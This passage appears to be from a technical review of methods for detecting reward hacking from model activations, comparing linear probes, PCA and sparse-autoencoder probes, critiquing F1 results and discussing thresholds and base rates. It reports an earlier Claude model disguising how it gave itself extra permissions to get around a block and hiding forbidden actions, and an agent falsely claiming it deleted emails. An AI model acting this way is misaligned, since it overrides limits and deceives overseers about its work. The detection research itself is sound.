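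The choice of layers is a bigger concern. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 to avoid layers specialised for predicting the next token. Activations in the last four layers may mostly reflect the next word, which anyone can read in the output without a detector.

For each token *t* and layer ℓ, the detector then calculates

$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma\Big(w_\ell^\top\, \text{PCA}_\ell\big(\text{Std}_\ell(\text{SAE}_\ell(h_t^{(\ell)}))\big) + b_\ell\Big)$$

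The SAE's encoder first turns the activation into 8,000 feature values. Std then standardises each value, PCA reduces them to a few components, and logistic regression turns the components into a probability. The training labels recorded only which adapter was running, so every token from the hack adapter counted as hacking, including words like "the".

The three steps after the encoder amount to a single weighted sum. If the columns of *V* are the PCA directions, *S* is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and *c* collects the constants, then

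$$p = \sigma(u^\top z + c), \qquad u = S^{-1} V w$$

At each token, this detector therefore differs from a linear probe on the raw activation only in the encoder's sparsity rule. The formula also shows that each principal component blends thousands of features, so using PCA loses the SAE's main appeal, because we can no longer explain a flag by one or two features.

PCA can also discard useful information. Wilhelm and colleagues compared 2, 64 and 256 components by how accurately a classifier on each layer could distinguish the control adapter from the hack adapter on new prompts. More components gave higher accuracy at most layers in all three models. This is expected after standardising, which gives every feature that is ever active a variance of 1. A feature that varies independently of the others is then unlikely to contribute much to the first two components, however well it separates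 the classes.

The last step combines the token probabilities into one score:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_{t,\ell}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the set of four layers. $\mathcal{T}$ is the reasoning section if the model was told to reason first, and the whole answer otherwise. The detector flags the generation if the score is at least 0.5.

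This is mean pooling, so the other tokens dilute a short hack. The values averaged are probabilities, so no token can contribute more than 1, however strong its evidence. If 8 of 200 tokens have a probability of 1 and the others have 0.2, the score is 0.23 and the detector doesn't flag the answer.

### F1 scores and the always-"hack" detector

The main results compare the detector's flags with GPT-4o's labels for the finished answers. These are the F1 scores when the models answered directly, without reasoning first:

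| Adapter (share of School of Reward Hacks data) | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (0%) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| Hack (100%) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

On the four unseen mixtures, F1 ranges from 0.760 to 0.946. Those look like good scores, but F1 can be high for a detector that has learned nothing. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it as

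$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of hacks flagged, *FP* the number of honest outputs flagged and *FN* the number of hacks missed. Take a detector that flags everything. If a share *p* of *n* outputs are hacks, then *TP* = *pn*, *FP* = (1 − *p*)*n* and *FN* = 0, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

| Share of outputs that are hacks | F1 of a detector that always answers "hack" |
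|---|---|
| 5% | 0.095 |
| 10% | 0.182 |
| 50% | 0.667 |
| 75% | 0.857 |
| 90% | 0.947 |

Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. A detector therefore has to beat that score, which depends only on the base rate.

Wilhelm and colleagues don't report what share of each adapter's answers GPT-4o labelled as hacks. If it labelled half of the 50% Llama adapter's answers as hacks, flagging every answer would score an F1 of 0.667, and the detector's 0.946 is very good. If it labelled 90% as hacks, the detector did no better than flagging every answer. Flagging every answer would also match the detector's lowest score on an unseen mixture, 0.760, if 61% of the answers were hacks. The share of hacks in an adapter's training data is a poor guide to the share in its answers, because an adapter trained on 50% hacks needn't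 hack half the time.

The control row also makes it unclear which class the scores count as positive. The control adapter was trained on honest answers and should produce hardly any hacks. If there are no hacks and no flags, F1 is zero divided by zero. The control's score of 1.000 in all three models could come from a software setting that returns 1 in this case. It could also mean that honest answers were the positive class, at least in that row.

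This matters for the adapters with little hacking data. If 5% of an adapter's answers are hacks and honest answers are the positive class, a detector that labels every answer "honest" has an F1 of 2 × 0.95/1.95 = 0.974, which is higher than any score in the 5% row. If hacks are the positive class and equally rare, the 0.907 for Falcon is remarkable. We can't tell from the table alone which case applies.

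The test sets may also have been small. Falcon's scores for the 10% and 90% adapters are identical to three decimal places, as are its scores for the 50% and hack adapters. Qwen's scores for the 10% and 90% adapters also match to three decimal places. Such matches are more likely when each score is based on few answers.

### How the score changes during reasoning

Wilhelm and colleagues also had the models reason for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens before answering, and averaged the detector's probability over each block of 64 tokens. In Llama, the probability started high and gradually fell. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late for the adapters trained on 5% or 10% hacking data and was more even for those trained on more. These patterns were similar at all reasoning lengths.

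If these results hold up, a detector that reads only the first or last part of the reasoning would work on one model and fail on another. It is less clear that the results show when a model starts to hack, because the classifiers learned to tell two adapters apart. A high probability early in the reasoning might only mean that the reasoning tends to start differently with each adapter.

The paper also reports that reasoning raised the average score of the 5% and 10% adapters compared with answering directly, mostly in Llama and Falcon. In Qwen the change was weaker or negative, and the control adapter's score stayed low. The paper suggests that extra computation amplifies reward hacking, though it stresses that the evidence is correlational. But the detector reads the reasoning section in one condition and the answer in the other, and this difference in the kind of text could shift the score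 even if the model hacks no more than before.

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* goes much further, concluding that such monitoring turns reasoning into a "highly sensitive, unmaskable diagnostic signal". The experiments don't support this, because none of the models had an incentive to hide its hacking from the detector or was trained to do so.

### What the detector learned to recognise

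The detector's average score rose with the share of hacking data in an adapter's training, fairly steadily in Falcon and Llama and with some levelling off in Qwen. This is the best evidence that the detector generalises beyond the two adapters it was trained on. But the score may have risen either because adapters trained on more hacks hack more, or only because their style is closer to that of the hack adapter. In either case, a classifier trained to recognise which adapter is running would give intermediate scores to adapters trained on a mix of data.

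*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), a later paper by two of the same authors, applies the same kind of score to agents in a text-based game. The Qwen hack adapter had a higher average score than the 50% mixture (0.966 against 0.894) but took openly exploitative actions far less often (1.9% against 45.0%).

A better test would compare hacks and honest answers from the same adapter, so that the adapter's style would be the same on both sides. The F1 scores for the mixtures partly do this, but they are hard to interpret without the missing base rates. An AUROC for each adapter would be easier to interpret and could be calculated from the existing scores and labels.

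Scoring the detector against GPT-4o's labels can't show that it finds hacks that aren't visible in the output. If an answer looked honest but came from a hack, GPT-4o would label it honest, and the detector's correct flag would count as a false positive. Wilhelm and colleagues argue that hacking can often be detected from activations when the output still looks harmless or ambiguous. To test that, they would need hacks confirmed by something other than the answer's text, such as a record of the files an agent changed.

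Wilhelm and colleagues report no probe trained directly on the raw activations, so it is also unknown whether the SAEs helped. Training such a probe would need only the same recorded data and a logistic regression. There is reason to doubt that the SAEs added much, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall gain across 113 tasks from adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones. If a raw probe matched the pipeline's scores, a developer could leave out the four SAEs and the PCA and run the detector with less compute.

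## Choosing between the three methods

Wilhelm and colleagues didn't test their detector against a plain linear probe, but researchers have compared the methods directly on other tasks, such as spotting ungrammatical sentences and recognising harmful requests. The plain probe usually did at least as well as the other methods. These results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, which is harder to define than most of those tasks.

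### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

SAE features should help most when there are few labeled examples, because a classifier that uses a few features that the SAE has already learned seems less likely to overfit than one with thousands of weights.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on their 113 tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. They used last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Besides SAE probes, they trained five ordinary classifiers: logistic regression on the raw activations, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

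For each task, the experiment selected the classifier with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. It did this once with only the five ordinary classifiers to choose from and once with SAE probes added. If SAE features help, the second test score should be higher on average.

Adding an SAE probe to the options can also lower the test score. Suppose the best ordinary classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe gets 0.91 on validation data by luck and 0.88 on test data. Choosing the SAE probe for its higher validation score then lowers the test AUROC by 0.02.

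With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks in these tests, but adding them never meaningfully improved the average test score.

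For mislabelled data, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this also made the validation labels wrong, they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe that used 128 features. Again, the SAE probe showed no meaningful advantage. This is discouraging for detecting reward hacking, where confirmed hacks are few and labels are often disputed, because these are the conditions in which SAE features should have helped.

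In one experiment, more than half of SAE probes' apparent gain over ordinary classifiers came from reading more tokens. On 60 of the tasks, the researchers took each SAE feature's maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last token. This raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat ordinary last-token classifiers from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers also compared SAE probes with attention probes on the raw activations, which read every token too.

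The same problem may explain why Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE features. They compared SAE features with raw activations pooled by taking the maximum of each entry, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly.

### Performance on unfamiliar data

Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression on raw activations usually held up better than an SAE probe when the test data changed. They compared the two on eight tasks, translating the test examples, changing the spelling of names or making similar alterations. This tested the other hope for SAEs, that features for specific concepts will still work when the data change.

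Their "living room" task shows that a feature can work well in one language and fail in another. The best feature for recognising the phrase had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Similarly, a feature that detects the rewriting of Python test files could stay inactive when an agent tampers with tests in another programming language.

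In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger test on harmful requests. They trained detectors on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to count its words or ignore it. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions.

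A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar test set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

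To see whether the SAE was losing information, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the loss. If these are differences in AUROC, the share of pairs ranked wrongly on unfamiliar prompts rose from about 0.1% to about 5%.

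They suggest that the SAE may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly, that its dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones, or that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The last explanation would apply at least as well to reward hacking, which takes many forms.

However, recognising a harmful request is probably easier than recognising a hack, because the evidence of harm is in the prompt. A near-perfect probe for harmful requests therefore doesn't show that a probe for reward hacking would be as accurate.

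SAE features did transfer better in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), in which the interpretability company Goodfire describes a system it built for the Japanese technology group. The system flags names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agent. Goodfire couldn't train on customers' real personal data, so it trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. On the real messages, SAE probes had higher recall than every classifier that used raw activations, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed the SAE version.

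Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, but the test resembles a common situation in which a team trains a detector on reward hacks it elicited and then has to catch spontaneous ones. Goodfire offers several possible reasons why the result differs from earlier work: the change from synthetic to real data may have been larger, the task was to classify individual tokens, much of the text was Japanese, and the SAE was relatively small, with eight features for every entry of the activation vector.

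The choice of classifier may also have affected the results. Goodfire used boosted decision trees on the raw activations and a random forest on the SAE features. Both methods build trees that split on one entry at a time. This suits SAE features, where a single entry can stand for a concept, better than raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many entries. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept the best classifier for each kind of input. But if it chose the classifiers by their scores on synthetic data, it may have rejected a linear probe that would have transferred better.

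The main alternative to the SAE probes was a small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. It matched the probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and did better when partial matches counted.

### Why linear probes can fail on new combinations

Linear probes can also fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. Suppose three concepts have perpendicular directions of length one: special-casing the test inputs ($v_1$), writing Python ($v_2$) and adding long comments ($v_3$). In the training data, every hack combines the first two and every honest program combines the last two. The difference-in-means direction is then

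$$(v_1 + v_2) - (v_2 + v_3) = v_1 - v_3$$

In the training data, hacks score +1 and honest programs score −1, so the natural threshold is 0. But a hack with long comments scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does an honest program without comments. The probe can't separate them because a lack of comments was as good a sign of hacking in the training data as special-casing was.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that superposition makes such failures worse, because a boundary that is linear in the concepts may not be linear in the activations. It estimates that for a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts and a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical activation vector has about 4,000 dimensions.

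These two numbers are rough because they come from formulas with unknown constants and match the formulas' results when those constants are 1. They are also for recovering all the active concepts, while a detector needs to recover only one.

The paper's alternative to a linear probe is sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of active features separately for each input, whereas an SAE uses one fixed encoder for all inputs. On synthetic data with up to 500 concepts, sparse coding's accuracy on combinations left out of training was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more concepts, sparse coding failed to learn good feature directions and became less accurate than the probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

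Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B. Sparse coding averaged 95.79% accuracy, a linear probe 95.62% and an SAE 94.63%. None of these tasks left out particular combinations of concepts from training, so the advantage on new combinations has been shown only on synthetic data. That advantage is a good reason to vary the hacks used in training, but it gives little reason to replace a linear probe with an SAE.

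### Tests where the true features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to check whether an SAE has found them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each activation has 768 entries and typically combines about 34 features. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a more general feature is active, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Every feature is a direction in activation space, so the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly.

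Logistic probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974. The best sparse autoencoder design reached only about 0.88, even in conditions that should suit it.

The comparison somewhat favors the probes. They learned from labels for every feature, while the SAEs learned without labels. The SAEs also had only 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because SAEs for real models also have fewer features than they are meant to recover. Finally, an SAE feature counted as active whenever its value was above zero, while a probe could learn the best threshold.

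Labels can make up for some of this. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained classifiers on 16 SAE features at a time, using the same artificial data. When the target was one of the 4,096 most common features, the classifiers reached an accuracy above 0.99 with almost every SAE. High accuracy on balanced classes is easier to achieve than a high F1 on rare features, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the result is consistent with the tests on harmful requests, where a single feature was a poor detector but a group of features with learned weights did almost as well as a probe on familiar data.

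Chanin mainly set out to check the tests that researchers use to rank SAEs, partly by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The most reliable test was inspired by Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. When it uses five features, a difference in accuracy of more than 0.008 between two SAEs is unlikely to be noise. For an older probing test with fewer tasks, that threshold is 0.035 when it uses a single feature. Two other tests, which delete features and measure the effect on classifiers, could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained.

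The finding that SAE probes don't improve on ordinary ones comes from a relatively trustworthy set of tasks. Claims that a new SAE design is better call for more caution, since even the 113-task test did not clearly separate variants of one design. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that wasn't statistically significant.

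### PCA against the other two

PCA followed by logistic regression was one of the five ordinary methods in the 113-task comparison, but the main results don't report its scores separately. If a developer keeps every component, PCA only rotates the centred activations. Rotation doesn't change the size of a weight vector, so logistic regression with the usual squared penalty gives the same scores as it would on the centred activations without rotation. PCA therefore affects this detector only if the developer discards components, which helps if they contain noise and hurts if they contain evidence of hacking.

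PCA does worse when the classifier can use only a few components. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) compared it with published SAEs and with independent component analysis (ICA) on three small models. ICA looks for directions along which the activations are least like a bell curve, such as one where most tokens score near zero and a few score very high. For each of eight text classification datasets, they ranked the components by how much their averages differed between classes, then trained a classifier on the top few.

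SAEs and ICA performed best, and ICA consistently beat PCA. This is consistent with the earlier point that a high-variance direction can be irrelevant to the classes. The tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article, differ greatly from detecting reward hacking, but a developer who wants a detector with only a handful of components should probably still not choose PCA.

Fitting ICA also takes much less data and compute than training an SAE. Liu and Han used one million activations per layer. They report that each SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and that the whole collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. ICA is worth trying when a model has no public SAE and the aim is a quick look at what its activations represent.

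### Accepting lower accuracy for features people can inspect

Some teams choose SAE features even though a raw probe is more accurate. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. On familiar examples, their probe on raw activations was 100% accurate and their SAE probe was 93% to 100% accurate. But another passage in the paper gives about 60% for the raw probe and 80% for the SAE probe, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, they lost by using SAE features.

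They kept the SAE probe because people can inspect its features and because it helped them decide which parts of the model to change. They used its weights to pick about 3% of the neurons in certain layers and fine-tuned only those. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the share of sycophantic answers to philosophy questions from 90% to 50%. Using the raw probe to pick the neurons reduced it to 54%. On political questions, the share rose from 50% to 80% with the SAE probe and to 86% with the raw one.

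SAE features thus had a modest advantage in this study, and only for changing the model. In a detector that just has to flag hacks, a readable feature is useful if someone will read it, for instance to explain a flag or to notice that the detector relies on the wrong thing.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that the probing experiments are weak evidence of how well SAEs break activations down into concepts. Marks thinks they test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and it might not, even with a perfect SAE. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features.

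Removing sparse autoencoder features could help when a team knows about a misleading pattern but has no examples that separate it from the behaviour of interest. Marks and others removed gender-related features from a profession classifier without needing gender labels, though they acknowledge that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task. For reward hacking, a team might remove features for code formatting if all its example hacks came from one model with a distinctive style.

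### Searching for behaviour nobody has labelled

The clearest advantage of SAEs over linear probes is that they can help a team find kinds of hacking it didn't know to look for. An SAE learns thousands of features without labelled examples of hacking, while a probe can only detect what its developer has already thought of and labelled.

The team can start the search by comparing two sets of transcripts, such as those from early and late in reinforcement learning. The team averages each feature's activation over each set, lists the features that changed most and reads the transcripts where those features are most active. If the transcripts show a new exploit, the team can label examples and train an ordinary probe. Such a search can find features like those that tracked duplicate messages and diary entries in the multi-agent game described earlier.

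Using a feature to choose which transcripts to label could save a lot of work when hacks are rare. Suppose 0.9% of transcripts contain a hack, as they did with HackTrace's neutral prompt. Reading 200 random transcripts would turn up about two hacks. If hacks are ten times as common among the transcripts where a certain feature is most active, reading 200 of those would turn up about 18. This sample would be biased because it would miss hacks that don't activate the feature, so the team would still need a random sample to estimate how many hacks its detector misses.

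SAE features can also reveal problems in a dataset. When Smith and colleagues looked for the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so the researchers corrected the data before running the final tests. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, and may have made the comparison less favourable to SAEs.

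Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one SAE feature often did not match the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and that in these cases the feature often seemed to be right. Three language models then labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. On the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, the single feature was more accurate than a logistic probe trained on the original labels. A team could look for hacks that a judge had labelled as honest in the same way.

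An SAE isn't always necessary for this. Kantamneni and colleagues found that checking where a logistic probe disagreed with the grammar labels also revealed the errors in them. But the probe needed labels to train on, and it provides only one direction to examine. A team whose own model has no SAE can run the transcripts through another model that has one, as Smith and colleagues suggest, because the purpose is to learn about the data.

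Researchers disagree about how much discovery matters. A member of the DeepMind team wrote that most of the impressive uses of SAEs are for discovery and generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated.

### Anthropic's monitoring of training transcripts

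In the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described using SAE features to monitor the model's reinforcement learning transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, an automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from later in training.

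*White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, adds that Anthropic trained the SAE on activations from a post-training snapshot of the model, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. This should help with the problem of unsuitable training text, since the model had already learned to act as an assistant. Some features were described as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features causally affected the model's behaviour.

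An SAE suits this kind of monitoring because one pass through its encoder scores every concept in the dictionary. With probes, Anthropic would have needed a labelled dataset for each concept. The drawback of an SAE is that each feature's description is a hypothesis about what the feature detects.

Some supporting evidence comes from episodes when earlier versions of the model took forbidden actions and tried to hide them. The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* reproduces Anthropic's account of these episodes. In one case, the model tried to get around a block by disguising how it was giving itself extra permissions. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while it reasoned about this. Anthropic concludes that these versions knew their actions were deceptive, even where the text left this ambiguous.

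The features seem to be active in the right places, but showing that the model is aware of what it is doing would take more evidence. A feature for concealment might also be active when a model explains how malware hides or carefully follows a rule about secret keys. Honest transcripts on the same subjects would be a good comparison. To measure how well the reward hacking features detect hacks, people would also have to label a random sample of transcripts and count both the hacks the features missed and the honest work they flagged.

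Even a low false-alarm rate is a serious problem because real cases are so rare. Anthropic's offline monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. If a feature were wrongly active in just 0.1% of honest transcripts, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Such a feature could still help in choosing which transcripts to read, but it would not be enough evidence that a model cheated in any particular one.

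### Making the choice

For a known kind of reward hacking with labelled examples, a regularised linear probe on the raw activations is the best starting point. An SAE or PCA stage is worth keeping only if it improves the results on hacks that were not used in training.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran all three methods on the same labels, but none of their tasks was reward hacking. A team could run a similar comparison on a dataset like HackTrace, recording the activations once, using the same split and pooling for all three methods, and choosing the number of PCA components or SAE features by cross-validation. Probes already score above 0.97 on HackTrace's ordinary test set, so testing on kinds of hack left out of training would leave more room for the methods to differ.

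The compute needed to run a detector rarely determines which method to choose. Goodfire's SAE has 32,768 features and takes activations with 4,096 entries as input, so its encoder needs about 270 million operations per token. That is far more than a linear probe needs, but less than 2% of what the 8-billion-parameter model itself needs. If the SAE uses ReLU or JumpReLU, each feature can be computed separately, so a detector that uses only 20 features needs about as much compute as 20 probes. A top-*k* SAE has to compute all its features to find the highest. Training an SAE takes far more compute than running it, but is unnecessary if a suitable one is already public.

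| Method | Labels needed | Accuracy on familiar data | Behaviour under shift | Inspectability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Dozens to hundreds of hacks, plus honest examples | Usually best or tied | Near perfect on new jailbreaks; can fail on new combinations of concepts | One direction, which people can study through its highest-scoring texts | Very low |
| First principal component | A few, to set the sign | Poor unless hacking dominates the variance | Unreliable, because a change in the data can change the component | One direction, which may track something irrelevant | Very low |
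| PCA plus a classifier | About as many as a probe | Close to a probe if enough components remain | Depends on which components remain | Low, since each component mixes many concepts | Low |
| One SAE feature | Enough to choose and check the feature | Often much worse than a probe | Can fail completely, as with "living room" in French | High, if the description is right | Low to run; high if the SAE needs training |
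| Several SAE features plus a classifier | About as many as a probe | Close to a probe | Usually worse than a probe; better in Goodfire's test | Good with a few features, poor with hundreds | Low to moderate to run; high if the SAE needs training |
| SAE used for discovery | None to start; some to confirm what it finds | Not a detector by itself | New data can reveal new features to examine | High, but people have to read the transcripts | Mostly reading time, plus any SAE training |

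## Setting a threshold and measuring error rates

A probe scores each generation, and a team that wants to act on the scores has to choose a threshold. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that any threshold will work well. AUROC compares hacks with all the honest examples, but a usable threshold has to be higher than nearly all the honest scores. Recall therefore depends on how the hacks compare with the few honest examples that score highest.

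### High AUROC with low recall

Suppose every hack scores higher than exactly 98% of honest examples. The AUROC is then 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest examples is above every hack's score, so recall is zero. If the team can accept a false positive rate slightly above 2%, recall rises to 100%.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a similar pattern with a probe for deception. They gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures such as conflicting instructions or broken tools. A judge model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The judge labels such a claim falsification. To build the probe, Zhang and colleagues ran the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash,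 and used the highest token score as the trajectory's score.

On real Gemini trajectories, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 falsified trajectories (18.9%) at a 1% false positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. With so few positives, the 95% confidence interval for recall at the 2% rate is wide, from about 41% to 71%, but recall clearly rises steeply between 1% and 5%.

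*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives further examples from outside reward hacking. A detector of high-stakes requests, which used both activations and text, had an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold meant to keep false positives below 5%, it caught 64% of the high-stakes requests and flagged only 0.7% of the others, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. A probe that predicts whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts, but it caught none of 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

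The detector with the highest AUROC therefore isn't always the best one at a given threshold. In an exploratory test, the same paper reports retraining a predictor of refusals to rank well only at low false positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Retraining for the 5% threshold lowered recall, so this kind of training doesn't reliably help.

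### False alarms per turn and per trajectory

Zhang and colleagues counted catches per trajectory but set their false positive rates per turn. An honest trajectory with many turns has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of *n* turns has a false positive rate of *p* and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *n* = 20 turns and a false positive rate of *p* = 2% per turn, the chance of at least one false positive in the trajectory is about 33% if the turns are independent. Turns in the same trajectory rarely are, and without independence the chance could be anywhere from *p* to *np*, or from 2% to 40%.

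The AUROC narrows this range. At the 2% threshold, 43% of the falsified trajectories scored too low to be caught. If 33% of honest trajectories had scored above the threshold, the probe would have wrongly ranked at least 0.43 × 0.33, or 14%, of all pairs of one honest and one falsified trajectory, and its AUROC could not have exceeded 0.86. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 means that it ranked only 2.1% of pairs wrongly, so at most about 5% of honest trajectories can have scored above the threshold. This assumes that Zhang and colleagues calculated AUROC over the same whole trajectories, as their counts of positives and negatives suggest. In that case, the false alarms were probably concentrated in a few trajectories. Counting the flagged honest trajectories would show whether they were.

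A similar mismatch can occur when a threshold is set on token scores but applied to answer scores. *Did you lie?* (2026) tried to reproduce a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The probe averages token scores over each answer, but the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest answers instead, recall on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

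A team can avoid both problems by first choosing the unit a person will review, such as a turn or a whole task. It then gives each unit one score and counts both catches and false alarms by unit.

### When hacks are rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 generations are hacks, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 99 of the 100 hacks. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 generations that aren't hacks, so half of its flags are wrong.

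In general, if *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

The detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested on HackTrace come close to the rates in this example. The researchers used half of the test problems to set each detector's threshold, measured recall on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

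| Detector | AUROC within problems | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations plus features of the final files | 0.997 | 91.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Two probes that ask the model about its honesty | 0.990–0.993 | 83–86% | 91–93% | 97–99% |
| Activations only, top-8 pooling | 0.987 | 79.1% | 92.0% | 98.8% |
| Features of the final files only | 0.985 | 44.0% | 74.6% | 93.6% |

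The honesty probes add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the agent's work, then read the activations at the last token. The last two rows have almost the same AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate differs by 17 percentage points. The top-8 detector did worse on editable tests alone than it did overall. Jiang and colleagues found that it caught only 70.9% of hacks on those tests at the same false positive rate.

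If the first detector's error rates stayed the same at other base rates, its precision would be:

| Base rate | At 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 48% |

About 20% of HackTrace's trajectories are hacks, so nearly every flag at the 1% threshold is correct. If only 1% of generations were hacks, most teams would do better with the stricter 0.1% threshold, which would miss about seven more hacks per 10,000 generations but avoid 89 false alarms. If only 9% of a detector's flags are correct, it shouldn't trigger penalties automatically.

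### Split by problem

The training set, the test set and the data used to set the threshold shouldn't share any problems. A random split of samples doesn't ensure this. Quan and colleagues point out that several reward hacking datasets use the same prompt for a hacking answer and an honest one, so a random split can put the two answers in different sets.

Published training and test splits are worth checking for overlap. In the refusal data used in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set. The overlap had little effect on the activation probe's AUROC, which was 0.934 on all the test requests and 0.942 on those that appeared in neither the training data nor the data used to set the threshold.

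### Calculate AUROC within each problem

Even with a clean split, a detector can score well by recognising which problems are easy to hack. Suppose a test set has two problems with ten attempts each, and a detector gives every attempt at the same problem the same score:

| Problem | Hacks | Honest attempts | Score of every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
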